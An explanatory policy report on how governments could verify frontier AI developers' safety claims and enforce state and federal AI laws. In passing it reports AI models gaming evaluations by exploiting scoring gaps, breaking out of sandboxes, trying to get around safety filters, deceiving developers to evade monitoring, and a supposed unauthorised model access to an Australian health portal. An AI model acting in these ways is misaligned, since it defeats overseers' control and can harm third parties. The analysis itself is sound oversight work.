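# Government verification of safety claims and civil enforcement for frontier AI developers

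## What a safety claim is, and who could check it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish statements about how dangerous those models are and how well the companies contain the danger. Government verification means that a public body, or a private one that it licenses, compares those statements with evidence the company does not control. If a statement is false or a promised safeguard is missing, civil enforcement can bring penalties, lawsuits and court orders, but not prison. Both practices are new. In November 2026, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that companies still did much of the testing themselves, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all relying on their own evaluation frameworks.

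### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws need a more precise definition, and most American texts use computing power. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The European Union sets a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models individually, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine regimes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer a definition that moves with the field, counting any system no more than a year behind the best.

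Legislators are worried about catastrophic risk from these models. California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A chatbot that gives one person bad medical advice falls outside the definition. Developers must also report critical safety incidents. In California, these include theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, but only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

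In a safety framework, a developer sets out which risks it tests for, at what level it acts, and what it then does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two such documents, the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, the company says it uses the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. This could matter in court because California penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, and a company in Anthropic's position might argue that the RSP is not the framework the law means.

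A developer publishes a transparency report with a new model to summarise the model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments. Developers often call theirs a system card, which California accepts as a transparency report. The contents are fairly similar across companies. The OpenAI card discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers topics from biological and cyber threats to safeguards and the model's use inside OpenAI. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, each covering all its models.

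### Four kinds of safety claim

These documents are full of safety claims, and it helps to sort them by what would make them false.

A capability claim concerns what a model can do. Anthropic states in the Opus 5 card that the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". CB-2 is the company's label for a model that could replace the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. The evidence is less clear-cut than that statement, because Opus 5 did about as well on automated tests as Claude Mythos 5, a sibling model, and slightly better on some of them. Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this field. The claim therefore depends partly on a comparison with Mythos 5, and anyone checking it would also have to check the judgement about that model.

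Safeguard claims concern the barriers around a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, says the company has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. Strictly read, the claim stays true as long as nobody has found such a jailbreak, so its value depends on how hard people looked. Release decisions can depend on safeguard claims. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable's safeguards as the reason the company can offer the model to everyone. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that early testing showed about 55% fewer blocked requests than with the previous version, and that the company described the safeguards as equally robust. Both can be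 true if the blocks that disappeared were false alarms, but a checker would want to see the requests to find out.

A process claim is about what the company does. For example, Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models. For Opus 5, it reported that fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs involved attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, attempts at illegitimate access. Someone checking this figure would first ask what share of outputs the company monitored. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers monitoring during training and evaluations, and sandboxing, which means running a model in a closed-off environment.

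The last kind of safety claim is a promise about future conduct. Under the RSP, Anthropic commits to evaluate its models regularly against its catastrophic-risk thresholds and to publish the findings. Only conduct after publication can break this promise, and whether it does depends on the exact wording. In February 2026 Anthropic amended its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, changing a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to one about "all future frontier models". Anthropic explains in the changelog that the new wording matches the original commitment. But the added word determines whether the promise covers a model that is more capable than Opus 4.5 but that Anthropic does not regard as frontier. In its February risk report, Anthropic wrote that it "expects" to publish such reports every three to six months, which is harder to enforce than a commitment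 to do so.

Safety claims also become outdated. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as "very low" in the July card and "low" in the September one.

### Why outsiders cannot check them unaided

An outsider with an ordinary account can learn something useful about a model. Gray Swan, a startup that pays for its own public assessments, did not need any developer's agreement to measure how often models cheat on a task by exploiting gaps in the scoring. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

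But a tester with only a user account cannot check most of the claims above. With the CB-2 claim, for example, if the public version of a model refuses to discuss pathogens, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. Anthropic can, because during development it keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The weights and test logs are also private, and outsiders have no access to a model used only inside the company.

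Developers also choose their own tests. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, and it writes the thresholds. Its August risk report lists updates to two of them, one for automated AI research and one for novel weapons. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. When developers give outsiders access, they usually do so under one-off contracts, and they can influence the timing and scope of the work and what the outsiders publish.

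More publication would close only part of this gap, because some of the material should stay secret. A detailed account of how a safeguard fails, for example, also shows people how to defeat it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information that developers have and governments generally lack, including plans for upcoming training runs, near misses, and cases where internal safety procedures failed or were not adopted. It proposes that developers give the details of training runs only to governments, but share information on risks and mitigations with other developers and independent experts as well.

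### Evaluation, compliance audit and adequacy assessment

People use "audit" for at least three different jobs. To check Anthropic's CB-2 claim, someone could run a capability evaluation, testing the model herself to measure what it can do, though she would learn little about the company. She could carry out a compliance audit, checking whether Anthropic ran the tests its framework requires on the right version of the model and then applied the protections it had promised. Or she could make an adequacy assessment, judging whether those protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level and whether CB-2 is a sensible threshold.

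An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set the start for 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. According to CSIS, legislators removed the requirement before the final text.

A compliance audit is weak because it takes the framework as given. A company that promises little will pass easily, and one that promises a lot may fail even if it is safer. Vague promises cause a different problem, because an auditor can hardly find a breach of a rule that leaves the decision to the company's judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's November card and agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have triggered the threshold.

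An adequacy assessment avoids this, but it requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, and there is no agreed answer. That is probably one reason legislators have found compliance easier to write into law. Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify a company's claims and to judge its practices against its own policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice.

### Who could do the checking

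A developer checking its own safety claim has access to everything, including the weights, logs and staff. But it has the most to lose from a bad result, and self-assessment has a poor record in other industries.

A hired or invited outsider sees what the contract allows. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and Frontier Design both tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Outsiders with such access can disagree with the company. Shortly before the release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, while Anthropic held that its new model did not cross the relevant threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the estimate leaves no room for confidence in Anthropic's conclusion. The evidence is less decisive than he suggests, because METR's figure concerned a different internal model (he considers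 the two reasonably close) and its central value is just under the doubling that Anthropic had used as a yardstick in September. METR could publish its estimate, but Anthropic still made the decision. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and put the best current practice on the lowest. Only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible, could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

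An independent verification organization (IVO) would also be a private body, but it would hold a revocable government licence. The terms of that licence, rather than a contract with the developer, could then determine what the IVO can see. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act takes this approach.

A government body can draw on classified knowledge of threats, which no private auditor has, and can compel answers if a legislature grants it that power. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5.2 before release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had testing agreements with five developers by June 2026, and the executive order of that month left such access voluntary. Kolt and colleagues write that a government recipient needs the ability to keep secrets, technical competence, the authority and resources to act, and independence. They add that governments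 will need time and talent to build up this combination.

The last possible checker is a court. The parties to a lawsuit can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, so a judge may see emails and test records that no invited tester saw. California's suit against OpenAI could expose such records. But a court acts only on a dispute someone brings to it, often after the harm has happened, and it depends on opposing experts to explain the evidence.

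### Civil and criminal enforcement

In a criminal case, a prosecutor acts for the state, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for prison. Fraud charges generally also require proof of intent to deceive, which would be hard to show against a company that ran sloppy tests and believed the results.

Civil cases require less proof than criminal ones. Depending on the statute, the plaintiff may be an attorney general, a regulator or an injured person. The plaintiff usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. The usual remedies are a civil penalty, which goes to the state; damages, which go to the injured party; and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop.

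SB 53 combines different enforcement routes and standards of proof. Only the Attorney General can sue for its civil penalty, so a customer who relied on a false safety claim cannot. Employees who report dangers can sue if the company retaliates. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the report contributed to the retaliation, such as a dismissal. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter civil standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Before either side has met these standards, a court can issue a temporary injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred.

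### From voluntary commitments to statutes

Brookings, another Washington think tank, describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into duties that a state can enforce. The main dates are as follows.

- **July 2023:** leading developers make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revokes it in January 2025.
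- **May 2024:** leading AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- **June 2024:** the European Union enacts its AI Act.
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** Governor Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- **March 2026:** the White House recommends a federal law that would preempt state AI laws.
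- **By June 2026:** Illinois approves SB 315, which makes third-party evaluation compulsory.
- **2026:** federal bills on frontier AI, including the FRONTIER Act.

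## Duties to publish, report and tell the truth

A company that breaks a voluntary safety promise may embarrass itself, but it faces little legal risk unless the promise misled a customer or an investor. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Developers still choose their own promises, but the Attorney General can now sue if they break them, fail to publish a required document, fail to report a critical safety incident, or make certain kinds of false statement.

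New York and Illinois have copied most of this, often word for word. New York's original RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, was stricter. It would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that it had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December but complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. She had already agreed changes with the legislature. The resulting amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which she signed on March 27, 2026, repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with one that closely resembles California's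 law.

Illinois came third. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### Who must publish what

The Illinois details below follow the engrossed text, a version from before final passage, of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
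|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework duty from January 1, 2028 |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has grounds for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
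| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

All three laws use the 10^26 threshold, but they put most of the duties on large developers. New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Because the laws use revenue to define "large", a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells very little has fewer duties, however capable its model. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would narrow this gap by counting a developer as large if, over 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

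Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report need only give a website, a way to get in touch, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, none of which concerns danger. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, state how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. Illinois requires these summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims".

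The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, protections, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the response to incidents. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording might help a court faced with a vague document.

A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the duty begins when it makes the model available to a third party. The developer instead sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the agency must agree to it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public.

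Developers in all three states may redact their publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years. They don't have to send it to the state, so a state lawyer who suspects that a redaction hides a failed test has to obtain the original. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would send the unredacted copy to the Commerce Department.

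### The ban on false statements

The three states use almost identical words to bar a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. They also bar a large developer from making such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". Both bans exempt a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

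The bans also apply outside the documents that the laws require, so a false statement in an interview, a blog post or testimony to a committee could break them. The ban on false statements about risk covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large ones, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but owes no civil penalty under it.

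The rule has more than one precedent. New York's 2025 bill prohibited "knowingly" false or materially misleading statements and omissions about safety documents, according to the unofficial *Guide to the RAISE Act*. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* recommended a ban on "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about whether a company had complied with its own framework. The proposal would let attorneys general seek civil penalties for material violations but give companies 30 days to correct them. Its wording is a little strange because it requires intent for false statements but not for misleading ones, and most false statements also mislead.

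California's bill was broader and harsher at that point. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, describes a ban covering statements about catastrophic risk and its management, with no exception for honest mistakes. The analysis does not mention statements about compliance with the framework, which were the subject of Anthropic's proposal. The final law also covers those statements, as Anthropic had suggested, though this does not prove that the company caused the change. Legislators did not adopt the 30-day cure period or the word "intentionally". A later analysis by the same committee records that they did add the good-faith exception.

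The federal bill would weaken the rule considerably. Under the July 22 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" the required subjects of a transparency report. This would not cover a knowing falsehood in an interview or a careless one in the report itself. The bill keeps a good-faith exception, but that would seem to add little, since the government would already have to prove knowledge. The bill would also preempt the three state laws, so Congress could end up replacing their broader rule with this narrower one.

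One objection in the forum discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* was that even the state rule will backfire, because companies will find it safest not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. This seems right about interviews and blog posts, which no law requires. It applies less to the required documents, because a large developer has to summarise its risk assessments, though it could keep the summary short and bland.

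### One claim taken through the rule

Suppose a large developer's system card contains the sentence "all agentic tests run in an isolated network". An agentic test gives a model tools and lets it act over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. The isolation is meant to stop the model from reaching real systems. The sentence and the facts below are invented.

The Attorney General would have to show that the sentence is a kind of statement the law covers. This is easy if the framework lists isolation as one of the company's protections, because the sentence is then about compliance with the framework. If isolation appears only in an engineering blog post, the company could reply that it was describing routine computer administration. The state probably has the stronger argument, since the definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a model that evades its developer's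 control.

The sentence must also be false or misleading. The word "all" helps the state, because a single test on a machine with an open internet connection makes the sentence untrue. "Isolated" is harder to disprove, because if the test machines can download software through a filtered gateway, the company may call the network isolated and an outside engineer may not. To settle this, the Attorney General would want the network settings, the gateway's logs and a list of every test, including any that contractors ran, none of which the state receives automatically. The company might also have isolated its final evaluations but run the same tasks with internet access during training. The sentence could then be literally true, depending on what counts as a test, and still mislead readers.

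The falsehood must also be material, though it need not have harmed anyone. None of the three laws defines "material". In American securities law, courts ask whether a reasonable investor would have thought the fact important, and a judge might borrow that test, substituting a regulator or a member of the public for the investor. A live connection during a hacking test would matter even if the model never used it, but an arithmetic exercise on a machine that could reach a clock server would not.

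The exception protects the company only if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose the head of safety approved the sentence because an engineer had assured her in the spring that the network was closed, and nobody checked again after the company changed its cloud supplier. She acted in good faith, but it is doubtful that the statement was reasonable. A company that scanned its test network every week but missed an unknown software flaw would have a much stronger defence. The exception therefore gives companies a reason to check their claims before publishing them.

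The laws leave courts to decide whose honesty counts if the head of safety believed the sentence but the engineer knew it was wrong. Courts will also have to decide who bears the burden of proof for the exception, though they often place it on the party relying on it. The laws contain no express duty to correct a transparency report that turns out to be wrong. A sentence that was reasonable in May does not become unlawful because the company finds the open connection in June. But if the company repeats the sentence in July, it makes a new statement and will find it very hard to argue good faith.

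The state can prove a violation more easily if the company also promised in its framework to do what it claimed. It then only has to show that the company ran a test outside the isolated network. The good-faith exception applies to false statements, not to failures to follow the framework, so an honest mistake is still a breach, though the penalty depends on how serious it was. Because of this risk, a careful lawyer will suggest that the next framework promise isolation "where appropriate".

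### A standard the company writes for itself

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticizes this weakness in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. ARI argues that nothing in the law prevents a large company from announcing that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company can drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. ARI adds that the state has no systematic way to find out whether companies comply, and has to rely on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

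ARI slightly overstates the point about doing nothing. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the Attorney General could argue that a page announcing that the company does nothing is not a framework. But a page of weak protocols would probably pass. The Assembly committee acknowledged in its July analysis that the bill prescribed no particular standards for these plans, and the final law adds none.

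ARI is right about dropped commitments. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification, but the law sets no standard for the justification. "Our competitors no longer do this" would presumably be enough. Because the 30 days run from the change, the public framework could include abandoned commitments for a month. However, a new framework does not cure an earlier breach of the old one.

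ARI presented New York's RAISE Act as a better model because it required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. The 2026 amendment removed those requirements. New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules, and it may consider further reporting and publication requirements. This power could improve what companies disclose, but it does not obviously let the department decide how safe companies have to be.

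Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act would address weak frameworks more directly. It would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have to review those requirements at least once a year. A framework that did nothing would fail to meet them, and a company could not avoid them by publishing a revised framework.

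But the bill gives very little guidance on how strict the minimum requirements should be. The regulations must address each subject listed in section 4(a), but officials could do that just by requiring a chapter on each. The list is also weaker than California's on an important point, because it has no separate item for applying protections when a model turns out to be dangerous. It covers setting thresholds, testing against them and reviewing the results of "such mitigation", whereas California requires developers to describe how they apply the protections.

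The bill's enforcement provisions also have a gap, which one added sentence would fix. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, frameworks would have to conform to the minimum requirements, but section 4(a) does not include this requirement, and the penalty in section 4 is for violations of that section.

Section 3 would not be enough as drafted, although it gives the Under Secretary the discretion to do what ARI wants. The regulations would have to require things that an outsider can check, such as named tests, the result that triggers each protection, and notice before a company weakens a commitment instead of up to 30 days afterwards. Companies could still drop promises that go beyond what the regulations require. That seems tolerable, because companies would stop making voluntary promises if the law bound them to every one.

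### How a false claim comes to light

Even a precise promise is of little use if nobody learns that the company broke it. Incident reports seem the obvious source of evidence, since they come from the company itself. A report that a model escaped a test environment would be strong evidence that the company broke its promise about isolated networks.

However, the state definitions of a critical safety incident are so narrow that the company might never have to file that report. Loss of control and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but by then the damage is enormous. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's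 July 2025 draft also counted stolen weights when nobody was hurt and loss of control that damaged only property. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control and any unauthorised access to the weights, though neither the bill nor the state laws define "loss of control".

The deadlines also differ in when they start. In New York and Illinois, the clock can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. In California, it starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, a term more open to dispute. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

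All three laws exempt incident reports from disclosure under public-records rules and provide only for anonymised annual reports, which begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Customers and rival researchers therefore cannot compare a company's system card with what it told the state, though officials can if they choose to.

Employees may know about problems that never qualify as incidents. In California, an employee who deals with the risk of critical safety incidents may report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. A false statement about isolated networks would break the law, so she could report it even if no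 model had escaped. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it.

The bill's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to manage these risks. The person most likely to notice traffic leaving a supposedly closed network is a network engineer, who may not be one of those employees and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protection, even though contractors may well run some of the tests. The section also doesn't protect disclosures to a journalist or to the owner of a computer that the model has broken into.

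Illinois has a similar section and adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. But it leaves out California's rules on burden of proof, legal fees and injunctions. The Act also creates no private right to sue, so an employee who loses her job would need to rely on other state law. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. CSIS found whistleblower protections in most of the regimes it compared and singled out RAISE as an exception.

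Victims are the remaining source. They have their own logs and no reason to protect the developer, and they may notice an intrusion before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Anyone can file an incident report with the state agencies, but the agencies must review only the reports from developers; they "may" review those from the public. A victim may also not know that an AI model was involved, let alone whose it was, and will then report an ordinary hack to the police.

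### The Australian Medicare portal

The case of the Medicare portal, part of Australia's public health insurance system, shows how much a reporting deadline can do. The access happened in June 2026, OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on September 10. To consider the case most favorable to the reporting laws, this report assumes that a frontier model had reached the portal outside its developer's control and that all of these laws were already in force.

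Under a 72-hour rule, a company that learned the facts on August 1 would have had to report by August 4, and one that learned them on August 31 would have had to report by September 3. The report would therefore have been due 7 to 37 days before the Australian government heard anything. California's 15-day limit would have made less difference, because a company that discovered the access on August 26 or later could have waited until September 10 and still met the deadline.

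Yet on these facts the state laws would probably not have required a report. Access to a website causes no death or bodily injury, so the developer would have had to report only if the model had also deceived it in the way the definition describes. The FRONTIER Act's broader definition would have covered the case, but the report would have gone to the Commerce Department, where someone would have had to decide to contact the Australian government. Neither the federal bill nor any of the state laws contains a general duty to tell the victim.

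If the developer had published the sentence about isolated networks and the access had come from a test, the portal's logs would have been good evidence that the sentence was false. Repeating it after August would have been very hard to defend. But the delay between June and August was probably the longer one, and a reporting deadline does not help when a developer has not yet noticed what its model did.

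## Checks carried out by a government body

Under the state laws, an attorney general must wait for a tip, an incident report or a victim. A government that tests models itself may notice a danger before even the developer does. How much it learns depends on whether the company can refuse to cooperate. A bill in the US Senate would make cooperation a condition of releasing a model. The European Union lets companies release models without a government test but can demand documents and access. The American and British testing institutes work by agreement, so a company can refuse.

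### Compulsory testing before release

The main proposal for compulsory testing is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced it on September 29, 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The choice of department makes some sense because its national laboratories design America's nuclear weapons and their staff already handle secrets.

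The duty to take part would fall on anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Unlike most of the state duties, this one has no revenue threshold. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That process seems too slow for a field in which developers keep finding ways to achieve the same capability with less computing power.

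Under the bill, the department could request any material it needs for the program, including the system's code, training data, weights, the interface or other software that runs it, and detailed information about its training and architecture. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an approving analysis from a research institute that wants governments to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, describes this as disclosing "essentially all information" before deployment. The bill requires less than that, because a developer must provide only what the Secretary requests. But officials who obtained the weights could, for example, train a model to stop refusing questions about pathogens and then test what information about them it can provide.

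The bill does not say how the department must protect the weights, and every extra copy gives a foreign intelligence service another chance to steal them. Officials could reduce this risk by running their tests on the company's own machines. The bill seems to allow this, since it does not require them to take a copy.

The tests would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, weaponization by an adversary of the United States, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which nobody can measure by testing one model in a laboratory. Loss of control includes behaving "contrary to its instruction or programming", a definition so broad that it applies to a chatbot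 that gives an operator four bullet points instead of the three requested. Officials would have to create a scale of severity to make the estimates useful.

The program would also have to try jailbreaks at least as good as those it expects from real attackers. For this it would use red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) about as skilled as sophisticated criminals. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties.

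The company would then get a formal report on the risks. Blumenthal said the program would also give the public "the information necessary to benefit from AI promises", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. But the text does not require the department to publish a result or compare it with the developer's system card. If the tests contradicted a published claim about biological weapons, the company and the department would know, but a state attorney general might never find out.

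### What would block a release

The bill bars a developer from deploying a system only if the developer has failed to take part or to hand over what the department requested, and it sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. It contains no safety criteria and no approval step, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model even if officials had just reported that it would help terrorists build a weapon. Some accounts make the bill sound stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met the bill's safety criteria, and Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, wrote of "testing and approval".

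The department might still gain a veto through delay. The bill does not define "participate" and sets no deadline for finishing a test. If a company has to wait for its report before it counts as having participated, a slow or hostile department could hold a model back for months. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to turn into active regulation. The bill does point toward active regulation, but does not make it certain. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan that recommends standards, certification and licensing, and it would update the plan every year until the program ended after seven years.

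MIRI complains that the bill requires no disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally. Neither event triggers a disclosure automatically, but the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run, and the duty to answer requests does not depend on release. An energetic Secretary could probably use that duty to examine a finished model that only the company's own staff use. She would first have to know that the model existed, though, and the bill creates no duty to announce a training run or report an incident.

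In 2026, a year after introducing the bill, the senators were still pressing for a vote on the 2025 text, but with new arguments. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their September letter to congressional leaders, in which they argued that recent hacking by swarms of AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger. They also wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

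Two other texts are easily mistaken for a new version. One title of U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill, the *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*, has very similar headings, including one on the obligation to participate. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 is a separate bill, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* attributes to three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner.

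### Other plans in Congress

Senate negotiators were considering a different way to check developers in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Developers would have a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was meeting this duty and could send government auditors to test its products. This would come closer to checking a safety claim than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does, because the company would first have to make its case, and the auditors would then know what to test. But Reuters could not establish which steps would count as reasonable, and the strength of the scheme depends on that.

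Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in those talks, was also working on a bill about nuclear and biological threats. It would require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Warner's proposal for a testing and verification process under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

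Companies have their own reason to want a statute, since without one officials may use their discretion unpredictably. In a letter that Senator Warner's office (2026) released on August 4, senators warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models while Chinese ones looked cheaper and easier to get. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026) likewise argues that a rigorous and predictable evaluation process needs a basis in statute, so that companies and their customers know the rules.

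Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote on December 1 in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what Congress would do about AI. With 56 senators, the party would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. President Trump had also suggested in September that existing powers were enough. Pending bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce theirs.

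### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a system in which officials request evidence before testing a model. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation it must already keep and any other information needed to assess its compliance with the Act. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. The Commission has been able to use both powers since August 2, 2026.

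A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it seeks and set a deadline. It must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that publishes a misleading claim and then repeats it to the Commission therefore runs a second legal risk. The Commission sent information requests in late August 2026, within a month of gaining the power.

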